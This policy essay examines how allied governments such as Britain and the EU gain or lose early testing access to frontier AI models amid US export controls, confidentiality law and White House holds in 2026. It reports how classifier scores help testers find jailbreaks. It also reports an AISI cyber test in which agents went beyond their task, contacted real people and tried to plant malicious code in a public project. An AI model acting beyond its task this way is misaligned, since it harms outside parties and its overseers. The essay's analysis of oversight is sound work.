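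AISI could have repeated Amazon's test on several models within days and told both sides what it found. Commerce might have been wary of asking AISI's testers because they had helped check the safeguards before launch, but they were still more independent than Anthropic or Amazon. Commerce could have arranged a licence for them, but nothing public suggests it did.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. By Anthropic's account, CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The result was good but took more than two weeks, and a second testing team might have shortened the argument.

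### Was the order legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

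In the letter, Lutnick mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The rule on military intelligence fits that fear, but the order applied to every country. Mayer Brown accepts that a model this good at cyberattacks could create such a risk, but still calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

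Commerce could argue that a ban on only a few countries would be easy to get around, because a Chinese officer could open an account while posing as a Canadian. That is a fair concern with a public model whose developer cannot check nationality, but it does little to justify cutting off AISI, since Anthropic knew exactly who the testers were.

The ground on emerging technologies raises a procedural problem. In a letter released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires. Kessler's evidence in July suggests that Commerce had skipped at least the interagency part.

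More basically, it is unclear what Anthropic exported. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three possibilities: the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), its outputs, and access to the running model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, not a tester in London who only sends questions and reads the answers.

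Some outputs, such as working code for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. However, Lutnick's order applied to the models themselves, regardless of what users asked, and did not identify a controlled item that the models would help build.

The US government's past statements weigh against treating remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that remote use of software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the bureau's website. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not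 by itself count as a release.

Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software does, because a user can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not turn every conversation with a model into an export.

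The argument against the order therefore seems stronger, at least for remote access. But the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to items subject to the regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June. It suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. If the bill became law, allies would lose their best legal argument against a similar order.

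Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argues that the government went beyond what the 2018 act and other laws allow.

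No ruling in the case appears to be public. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may find there is nothing left to decide. Legion could respond that Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again.

Even a strong legal case would be of little use to an ally in a capability crisis. A developer that faces criminal penalties will comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did, and a court is unlikely to settle such a new question within days.

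### The access lists of July

Washington kept some control over access after the licence requirement ended. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies needed approval for their lists of partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

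The companies' own statements support the account from two unnamed sources, which would be thin evidence alone. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access at the government's request and told the government who its partners were. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over Glasswing after the legal controls had ended.

Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the process in the president's June order. A company that had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for more than two weeks would probably not feel free to refuse, even if the White House is right that no law forced companies to take part.

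An informal list can be worse for an ally than a licence requirement, which comes with an application procedure and a document that a lawyer can challenge. An institute left off a list might not know whom to ask. The White House's hold on British access that autumn was also a request to companies rather than an export order.

### Which loans an export order would block

An order like the one of 12 June affects some kinds of lending much more than others:

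| Loan | Would the developer need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A British evaluator tests the model from London | Yes |
| A British evaluator on loan in Washington uses the model | Yes, unless they are a lawful US resident |
| An American evaluator on loan in London uses the model | Yes, because the access goes abroad |
| An American evaluator in Washington runs a test that AISI designed | No |
| AISI sends Washington its software or results from earlier tests | No, because the developer gives nobody access |
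| An American agency sends London a summary of its findings | Probably not |

Britain and the United States could still help each other under such an order. AISI could send CAISI its test questions and grading rules, and CAISI could run the tests and send back the scores. This is realistic, since CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards while the public could not use the model. A British evaluator could also fly to Washington to advise on the tests without accessing the model.

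Transcripts are a harder case because they may contain working attack code, which officials might treat as controlled technology even if the model's developer plays no part in sending it. A lending government would be wise to have its lawyers look at a sample transcript in advance.

The main loss is independence, because CAISI would choose how to run the model and which results to send, and AISI could not check them. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence that allies need in a shared crisis. I expect the harm to be greatest when American officials and an American developer disagree about the facts.

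The EU has an additional problem because its AI Office can legally demand access, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes. If BIS sent another letter, a developer could face a European demand for access and an American threat of prosecution for providing it. The developer could apply for a licence, but Washington would decide whether to grant it.

### What an exception would have to say

A licence exception in the export regulations lets anyone who meets its conditions make the export without applying for a licence. An exception for allied evaluators would let a developer keep their accounts open when it had to close everyone else's.

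Some politicians have shown interest in a more predictable system. In a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked the administration on 3 August whether it would use export controls on foreign nationals again, and how it would avoid cutting off allied users. An exception for evaluators, which they did not propose, would address part of their concern.

The exception should name institutions, such as AISI and the EU's AI Office, instead of whole countries. It should cover all their testers, whatever their nationality, because otherwise AISI would have to check the nationality of its international staff during a crisis. It should also mention secondees, to avoid disputes about whether they count as employees.

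The text should let testers use the model on the developer's servers, including versions with the safeguards off, but not receive the weights. Evaluators can do most of their work without the weights, and withholding them removes the most serious risk of theft. The text should let an institute share findings with its own ministers and with named allies, but forbid it to share the login.

Most importantly, the exception has to override is-informed letters, including future ones. Lutnick's letter required an "individually-validated license" for every foreign person, so an exception that gave way to such a letter would fail when allies needed it. Commerce should still be able to suspend one institute's access quickly, for instance after a login is stolen, if it gives its reasons in writing.

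American officials could reasonably object to giving up some control over a model when they were most worried about it, especially since they already feared that access abroad could leak. Semafor reported that Washington was concerned about a Mythos partner with alleged links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. But a small government institute with registered accounts and complete logs is much easier to supervise than a telecoms company. AISI had also worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the public could use the model, so letting AISI continue would have added little risk.

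As a simpler first step, Commerce could issue each developer a licence in advance for a few named institutes, which would not require a new regulation. The licence should cover future models as well as current ones, or it would be out of date within months. Congress could give allies more lasting protection by writing the exception into the Remote Access Security Act.

According to a University of Surrey press release, a paper recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could include an export control exception. The exception would permit a developer to give allied evaluators access but wouldn't require it to, and the White House could still ask the developer to refuse.

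## Commercial confidentiality and the developer's consent

Even if an export licence allows it, a developer may not want allied testers to see its work. Much of what it gives government testers is commercially secret, and it usually expects the material to stay with the institute that received it. An ally that wants the material, or findings based on it, may therefore need the developer's consent.

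### What developers hand over

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what a developer shares. Over about a year the company gave both bodies early versions of its constitutional classifiers, the filters that catch attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also gave them models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, along with descriptions of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on which requests to block.

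Competitors would like to know how a developer's safeguards work, and even whether it has an unreleased model. AISI gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and restricts the details to a list of named people. In January 2026 a British minister refused to tell parliament which companies had given AISI early access, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

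A leak to the public could be worse than a leak to a competitor, because anyone could use a published jailbreak until the developer fixed it. Another government might use the jailbreak for its own hacking, or help a domestic competitor. That government might also regulate the developer. AISI can't fine anyone, but the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that speaks frankly to AISI therefore has good reason to object if AISI forwards the conversation to the Commission.

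Evaluators also have confidential information to protect. The AI Security Institute wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, which would help keep the questions out of training data.

### Why deeper access makes better tests

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A tester with an ordinary account tries two attacks, which score 0.95 and 0.55. The classifier blocks both, so the tester can't tell which came closer to working. A tester who can see the scores knows that the second attack nearly worked and can improve on it.

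Anthropic gave the government testers these scores as they worked. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards on many kinds of request. One led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that one flaw. The company concluded that deeper access "enables more sophisticated vulnerability discovery".

Anthropic chose which results to publish and did not compare these testers with a similar team that had less access, but the explanation is still convincing. The scores and lists of weaknesses that improve a test would be just as useful to a criminal, so giving testers access to them also increases the harm a leak could do.

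Anthropic found that long cooperation helped testers find more complex flaws, and it was in daily contact with them at critical times. An experienced AISI evaluator would therefore be much more useful to an ally than a newcomer. But the evaluator will still remember what one developer revealed in confidence when the ally asks about another developer's model. Before a loan, each developer should know which of its secrets the evaluator has seen and what the evaluator may tell the ally.

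### The testing agreements

The public agreements between developers and governments are short. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with Google DeepMind that December. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for continued joint research on security risks. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" for 36 months.

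Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and neither has a clause on passing commercial secrets to an ally. They also leave any binding agreements unaffected, so the enforceable confidentiality terms are probably in unpublished contracts. AISI has similar commitments from OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer.

The US AI Safety Institute expected some sharing under its first agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered models before and after release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration with" its British partner.

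By May 2026 the American centre had renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre also signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026)). It is unclear whether the renegotiated agreements kept the British role.

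The journalist Madison Alder reported that the UK's AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and sent the results to the American institute. Anthropic mentioned this in its launch announcement, so it evidently did not mind. But this case doesn't show that AISI could have sent the results over Anthropic's objection.

The later work on classifiers avoided the problem because Anthropic itself gave both institutes access. NIST (2025) described the evaluations as a partnership with AISI. Two institutes that already have the same material need permission for far less. Allies without such access could seek their own agreements. The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic has no legal effect, but it allows for separate arrangements on particular subjects, which could include confidential test results.

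None of the published agreements has an emergency exception. The US–UK memorandum between the institutes does not provide one either, since it makes sharing subject to national laws and contracts.

### What the law allows

Where an agreement is silent, the answer depends on the law of the government that holds the finding:

| Law | Can a finding go to an ally without the developer's consent? | Emergency exception |
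|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Only if it reveals no protected business information, or another law authorises the transfer | None |
| US Freedom of Information Act | The act covers requests from the public, not exchanges between governments | Faster handling of urgent requests, with the same exemptions |
| UK duty of confidence | Sometimes, if the public interest is strong enough | No fixed exception, but courts can excuse a disclosure |
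| UK Freedom of Information Act | The act covers requests from the public, not exchanges between governments | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state | None by name, but officials may still issue warnings |

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for American federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. The act also covers what officials learn through "any examination or investigation", so it may apply to a flaw that CAISI's own testers discovered. A warning that a model can take over a small network probably reveals no trade secret, but an explanation of how the testers got past the safeguards might.

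Congress has authorised the Food and Drug Administration to share some company secrets with foreign regulators. CAISSI does not appear to have similar authority, so it would be wise to get the developer's consent before sharing anything technical. The emergency rule that lets an agency head disclose classified information does not extend to trade secrets. A British secondee may also not count as a federal employee under the act, in which case showing them the developer's files could be an unlawful disclosure.

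A developer will share less if it expects its secrets to become public under the US Freedom of Information Act. The act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", and in 2019 the Supreme Court interpreted "confidential" broadly in a case about supermarket sales data. But CAISI produces its own test results, so it may have to rely on another exemption to withhold them unless they would reveal something the developer supplied.

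A cooperative research and development agreement closes much of this gap because it lets the agency keep commercially sensitive results from the public for up to five years. It is unclear whether the testing agreements with developers are of this type.

Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act. AISI must honour its contracts and the duty of confidence, which English courts impose on anyone who knowingly receives confidential information. Courts sometimes excuse a breach. In 1984 the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish leaked documents that cast doubt on a police breath-testing device. In 1989 it sided with a psychiatrist who had sent the authorities a report on a dangerous patient against the patient's wishes.

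A private warning from AISI to an ally would resemble the psychiatrist's report, because it would go only to people who could prevent the harm. Such a disclosure is the nearest thing to an emergency exception in British or American law. But AISI could not be sure that a court would agree, and an angry developer could end its access without going to court.

Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, officials can refuse to release information that a company supplied in confidence, if releasing it would give the company grounds to sue. To withhold AISI's own results, they would probably need the weaker exemption for commercial harm, which they must weigh against the public interest.

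Borrowed testers also risk prosecution themselves. The American Economic Espionage Act and Britain's National Security Act 2023 both make it a crime to take trade secrets for a foreign government without permission, and neither exempts allies. Testers should have written permission before they send any technical information home.

The EU's rules are better suited to lending. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on everyone involved in applying the Act, which would include a borrowed evaluator. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states can exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" without the developer's consent, provided they have an arrangement with those authorities to protect it.

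AISI may not count as a regulatory authority, since it has no power to regulate anyone. The EU and Britain could settle this in advance by naming AISI in such an arrangement. Until then, the Commission could safely send Britain a general warning, but it would have a weaker legal basis for sending the details of a developer's safeguards.

### AISI's incident of summer 2026

A developer also has to trust the lender's security. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, showed that even an experienced institute could lose control of a test. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

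AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the task, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the agents did not break out of their test environment.

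AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but its agents had begun contacting strangers three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A developer would reasonably worry that the institute might also be slow to notice a stolen login.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of its evaluations could resume. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. These are sensible changes, but an ally that wanted to borrow AISI's most dangerous cyber tests in August or September would probably have had to wait.

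Developers could ask lenders and borrowers to meet a common standard. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, would be a good start. It recommends logins that expire quickly and emergency shutdowns that the testers have practised, and it warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to contain an agent.

Developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic can fairly demand better security from government testers, but it cannot fairly claim that its own offices are safer.

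### If the testers had been on loan

Who would have to pay if the maintainer had accepted the code, the code had damaged other companies' systems, and the person running the test had been on loan?

If a British secondee had run the test in Washington for CAISSI, the United States would be the obvious defendant, because the Federal Tort Claims Act counts people who temporarily work on behalf of a federal agency as its employees. An American company could sue, though the government might escape liability by arguing that allowing internet access was a policy judgement. A British or Australian company would be worse off, because the act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court decided in 2004 that this exclusion covers injuries suffered abroad, even if the mistake was made in the United States.

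If the same tester had worked remotely from London, Britain would be the more likely defendant, and victims could sue it in a British court. An American victim would struggle to sue Britain in an American court. In 2017 an American appeals court rejected a claim by a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad.

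The British government might not be liable for the actions of an American secondee at AISI. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 limits its liability for its officers to those it has appointed and pays from public funds, and Washington would normally pay the secondee. Anyone harmed could argue that the secondee was acting as Britain's agent, but would have to prove this before the court considered what went wrong. English courts can sometimes hold a lending and a borrowing employer jointly liable, but this is harder when the lender is a foreign state with immunity.

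The victim would usually have to prove negligence too. AISI's report would help the victim, because AISI accepts in it that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the task as necessary to finish it. The law firm Pinsent Masons also notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI could reply that such instructions had not seemed necessary for earlier models. The developer would point out that its filters were off at the testers' request, and the victim would answer that nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone.

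A loan agreement should settle liability for any harm the test causes beforehand. The government that directs the test should compensate victims first, wherever they live, and then recover a share of the cost from the lender if its tester ignored instructions. The tester should not be personally liable for an honest mistake. The agreement should also name someone who can stop the test at any hour, because stopping the agent is much better than compensating victims afterwards.

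### Three ways to protect secrets

A developer could consent in advance by signing a standing permission that names the institutes that may receive findings, what they may receive and what would count as an emergency. It would probably insist that the recipients neither pass the findings on nor use them to fine the developer. This is the quickest arrangement in a crisis, because nobody has to reach the company's lawyers before sharing findings. But a developer is unlikely to promise much about models it hasn't built yet, and it could refuse to renew the permission after a dispute.

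Sharing results in tiers limits how much the developer has to permit. AISI could immediately send an ally its conclusion and any safety advice, and tell the developer at the same time. The developer might then have 24 hours to identify trade secrets in the scores and test conditions before AISI sent those too. AISI would need the developer's explicit consent to share transcripts and details of the safeguards, and would send them only to named people. The tear line in an intelligence report similarly separates a version that can be shared more widely from the sensitive detail. However, an ally with only the summary has to take AISI's word for the result.

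Testing on the developer's premises keeps the model and its documents where they are. An allied evaluator could see more than the developer would send abroad, and engineers would be on hand to fix problems. But the developer might learn the ally's questions, and the evaluator might have to leave the transcripts behind. An evaluator who isn't a lawful US resident could still need an export licence.

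Software may eventually let evaluators do some of the same work without travelling. In March 2026 the American centre agreed to study methods of confidential testing with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data that stays with its owner, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). Ideally, the developer's computers would run the evaluator's test and release only the approved result, without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model's weights. This is still research, so no government should rely on it in the next crisis.

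For most crises, the best arrangement is for the developer to consent in advance to the sharing of tiered summaries. This lets governments share a warning within hours and leaves the most sensitive secrets for negotiation. On-site testing is better when the ally doubts the lender's conclusion and has to see the model with its safeguards off.

### Who controls what governments learn?

The main objection to all of these arrangements is that they let the developer shape what governments learn. A company whose consent is required can withhold it until after a launch. One that reviews summaries can call an embarrassing number a trade secret, and one that hosts the tests can choose which version of the model visiting evaluators see. Even Anthropic's account of its work with the institutes, though helpful, was written by the company being tested.

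Developers already have most of the control over what reaches allies, because AISI and CAISI test their models by agreement. If the institutes insisted on sharing everything with allies, developers could give them less access. An ally is better off with a summary from testers who had deep access than with a full transcript from testers who had only an ordinary user account.

Governments can also limit the developer's influence over the summary sent to the ally. The developer should be able to remove a technical detail but not change the conclusion, and the ally should see where cuts were made. If the developer misses the review deadline, the summary should be sent anyway. AISI already reviews and approves its planned experiments and a draft of the report before it receives a model. If AISI gave that plan to the ally in advance, the ally would notice when a planned result was missing.

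It is harder to stop a developer from offering an unrepresentative version of the model. After release, governments can repeat some tests on the public version and ask about any large difference, but in a capability crisis they may have to make their decision before then. The EU can fine a company that gives misleading information, which makes cheating riskier. Britain and the United States rely more on developers wanting to be invited back.

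AISI's incident report is some evidence that cooperation need not make an institute timid. AISI named both companies' models, described what they had done, and admitted its own mistakes. It is less clear whether a developer would let an institute send such a report to an ally a week before an important launch.

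## When allies want different things from the same model

A developer willing to let an allied government test its model may still hold back because its own government asks it to. This happened to Britain in the autumn of 2026. The British and American governments both thought the newest American models could be dangerous, but they disagreed about who should examine them first.

### One ability, several uses

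A model that is very good at finding software flaws is a valuable export. A bank can use it to find flaws in its own software before criminals do, and an intelligence service can use it to attack a foreign network. It is also a threat to anyone who is slow to install updates. All of these uses depend on the same ability, so a government cannot easily keep one and ban the rest.

Even a single government can struggle to decide which goal matters most. Around March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it. Two months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was writing guidance to let agencies get around that decision and use Anthropic's new models. It was also preparing to control the release of the most powerful models from every American company.

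The home government gets the tax revenue and military advantage from a model, and much of the blame if someone misuses it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the White House now judged allies by how they could help the United States win the AI race. On that view, the United States can trade access to a model for an ally's help.

A lending government wants its testers to see new models early, because their skills and tools soon go out of date. It may also hesitate to pass findings to other allies for fear of annoying the home government and losing access. A borrowing government mostly wants a quick answer about its own hospitals and banks. It may have an economic interest too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in July that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to abilities that could transform its economy and national power.

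These interests conflict most over timing. The home government can usually wait, because its own agencies already have the model.

### Mythos 5.1 launches without British tests

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like their predecessors, they were one model with two levels of safeguards, and only vetted users could get the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes their overall cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. METR, the American non-profit, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, but AISI did not test the model before launch. According to The Next Web, the *Financial Times* called this a first for a major model and said comparable American organisations did get access.

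AISI could still have opened an ordinary Fable 5.1 account, and Fable 5.1 would look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. But its safeguards would probably have blocked many of AISI's harder cyber tests. AISI also lost the chance to influence the launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before release.

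Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to reach more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that the government was involved. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted the restriction. He may be right, but the order would then have been in force for more than three weeks before the press found out.

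At about the same time, however, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The exclusion therefore began with one company's model, and British officials found it hard to tell whether it was Anthropic's decision or a new American policy.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

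Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The security reason stops applying once the Americans have fixed their systems, but the companies' nationality would justify a hold for as long as the White House wanted one.

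The official's claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with events. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, and it had just tested GPT-6 Astra. American agencies may have gone first both times and finished early enough for the British to follow before release. If so, the order of testing was not new, but the American review now left the British no time to test before launch.

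Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The security reason for withholding these models is weaker than for Mythos 5.1. Once a model is on general sale, anyone in London can use it, including criminals, so withholding it from AISI does little to protect American systems. AISI would still have lost access to the models before launch, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards.

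The British government was careful in public when the Mythos 5.1 story broke. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with developers, "including Anthropic". According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the spokesperson added that Britain would "continue to test the most advanced models". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

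AI minister Kanishka Narayan lobbied the Americans in private. This was probably the right approach, because Britain could not force anyone to provide a model and a public quarrel with Anthropic would not have changed the White House's mind. But lobbying had failed a few months earlier, when Keir Starmer's government sought an exemption from the June export directive. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment.

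### What changed on 11 October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the *Straits Times*, said that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher adds that the access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the reversal followed Narayan's lobbying. The American government and the two companies that Reuters asked did not immediately comment.

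| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI launch Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 11 October | The *Telegraph* reports the reversal |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2, which AISI has tested |

The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably went about 40 days without access to Anthropic's strongest model, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model's successor 69 days after that launch, so AISI probably lacked access for more than half the time that Mythos 5.1 was the company's strongest model. Even 17 days could be too long in a capability crisis.

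The White House dropped its request, but apparently nothing replaced it. The two governments have not published an agreement, a time limit for American reviews or a promise not to repeat the request. It is unclear why the White House changed its mind. Lobbying may have worked, or the American reviews may have finished. Reuters saw a softer attitude to safety more generally, because two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Britain does not seem to have agreed to stay silent in return for the reversal, since Narayan was preparing a speech for the following day saying that the developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

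The AI Security Institute (AISI) did test Anthropic's next Mythos model, which was released on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the system card has a section on AISI's testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, also draws on its pre-deployment tests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which suggests that OpenAI was cooperating too, though AISI published that result after the model's launch.

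In September, The Next Web suggested that the Mythos 5.1 decision would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release. Opus 5.5 came next and apparently did not reach AISI in time, but Mythos 5.2 did. The exclusion was therefore temporary, but Britain had little control over when it ended. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or how its time with Mythos 5.2 compared with that of the American agencies.

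### Europe waits for Mythos

The European Union waited longer. The European Commission spent the spring asking Anthropic for Mythos without success, while OpenAI offered the Commission a similar model in May.

RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. OpenAI may have been helpful for the same reason, since the office was about to gain enforcement powers and OpenAI could build goodwill while its competitor took the criticism. The two companies' different responses show that developers have some freedom when their home government has not intervened, and that an ally can benefit from competition between them.

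Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. On 2 June it announced wider access to Mythos, which RUSI interprets as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. The same day, Trump signed the order offering American agencies the first look at new models. The export directive followed ten days later and ended the access Anthropic had just offered the EU.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about five months after the Mythos Preview announcement, but it still lacked Mythos 5.1. Access to the older model was useful because it can still find flaws in the software that European hospitals use. However, ENISA could not use it to tell ministers what the newest model could do. Anthropic may have found ENISA easier to accept than the AI Office because ENISA mainly helps defend networks and cannot fine a model developer.

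France sought a more general solution by proposing access for trusted partners at the G7 summit it hosted in Evian in June. European leaders met Trump and developers there, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the export directive and that the talks were inconclusive.

A small group of governments with agreed security rules is still a good idea, because Washington could trust it much more easily than every foreign customer, and members would not have to lobby for each new model. Deciding who belongs is difficult. Under Trump's June order, the American government helps choose the trusted partners, and it would have to give up some of that control if other countries had a say. A group limited to the G7 would also leave out Australia and Singapore, which have both run models in the International Network's joint tests.

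### The case for American review first

The American position is strongest when a model can find many serious flaws and few people have it yet. American agencies know their own systems and can order repairs to them. If someone stole an ally's login before the repairs were finished, the thief could attack those systems with a model that their defenders had barely begun to use. The White House had also set up a way to organise repairs. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), originally a CNBC report, says that in July the administration launched a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities with private companies.

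The Americans had some reason for concern, because in July AISI had taken three days to notice that its agents were contacting strangers. A short delay while AISI tightened its security would have been reasonable.

American voters will also expect their government to answer for what American models do. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by The Next Web, argues that the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. To officials who hold that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

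These arguments justify a short head start, particularly for a model like Mythos 5.1, but not an open-ended hold. AISI can test a model without holding its weights, which limits the extra risk of giving it access. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the *Guardian* in October that the AI companies themselves lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Washington could reduce the risk of theft more by helping the companies protect the weights than by keeping British testers out.

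### The case for early allied access

The British argument, as the Cabinet Office spokesperson put it, is that "these risks do not stop at national borders". American and British hospitals use much of the same software. If AISI finds that a model can break into that software, its maker can issue an update that protects patients in both countries.

American users have also benefited from early access, because government testers' findings led Anthropic to improve its safeguards. Excluding AISI may therefore have made the product slightly less safe for those users. A second team is especially useful when a model surprises everyone, because the first may have missed an ability or given the model too little time.

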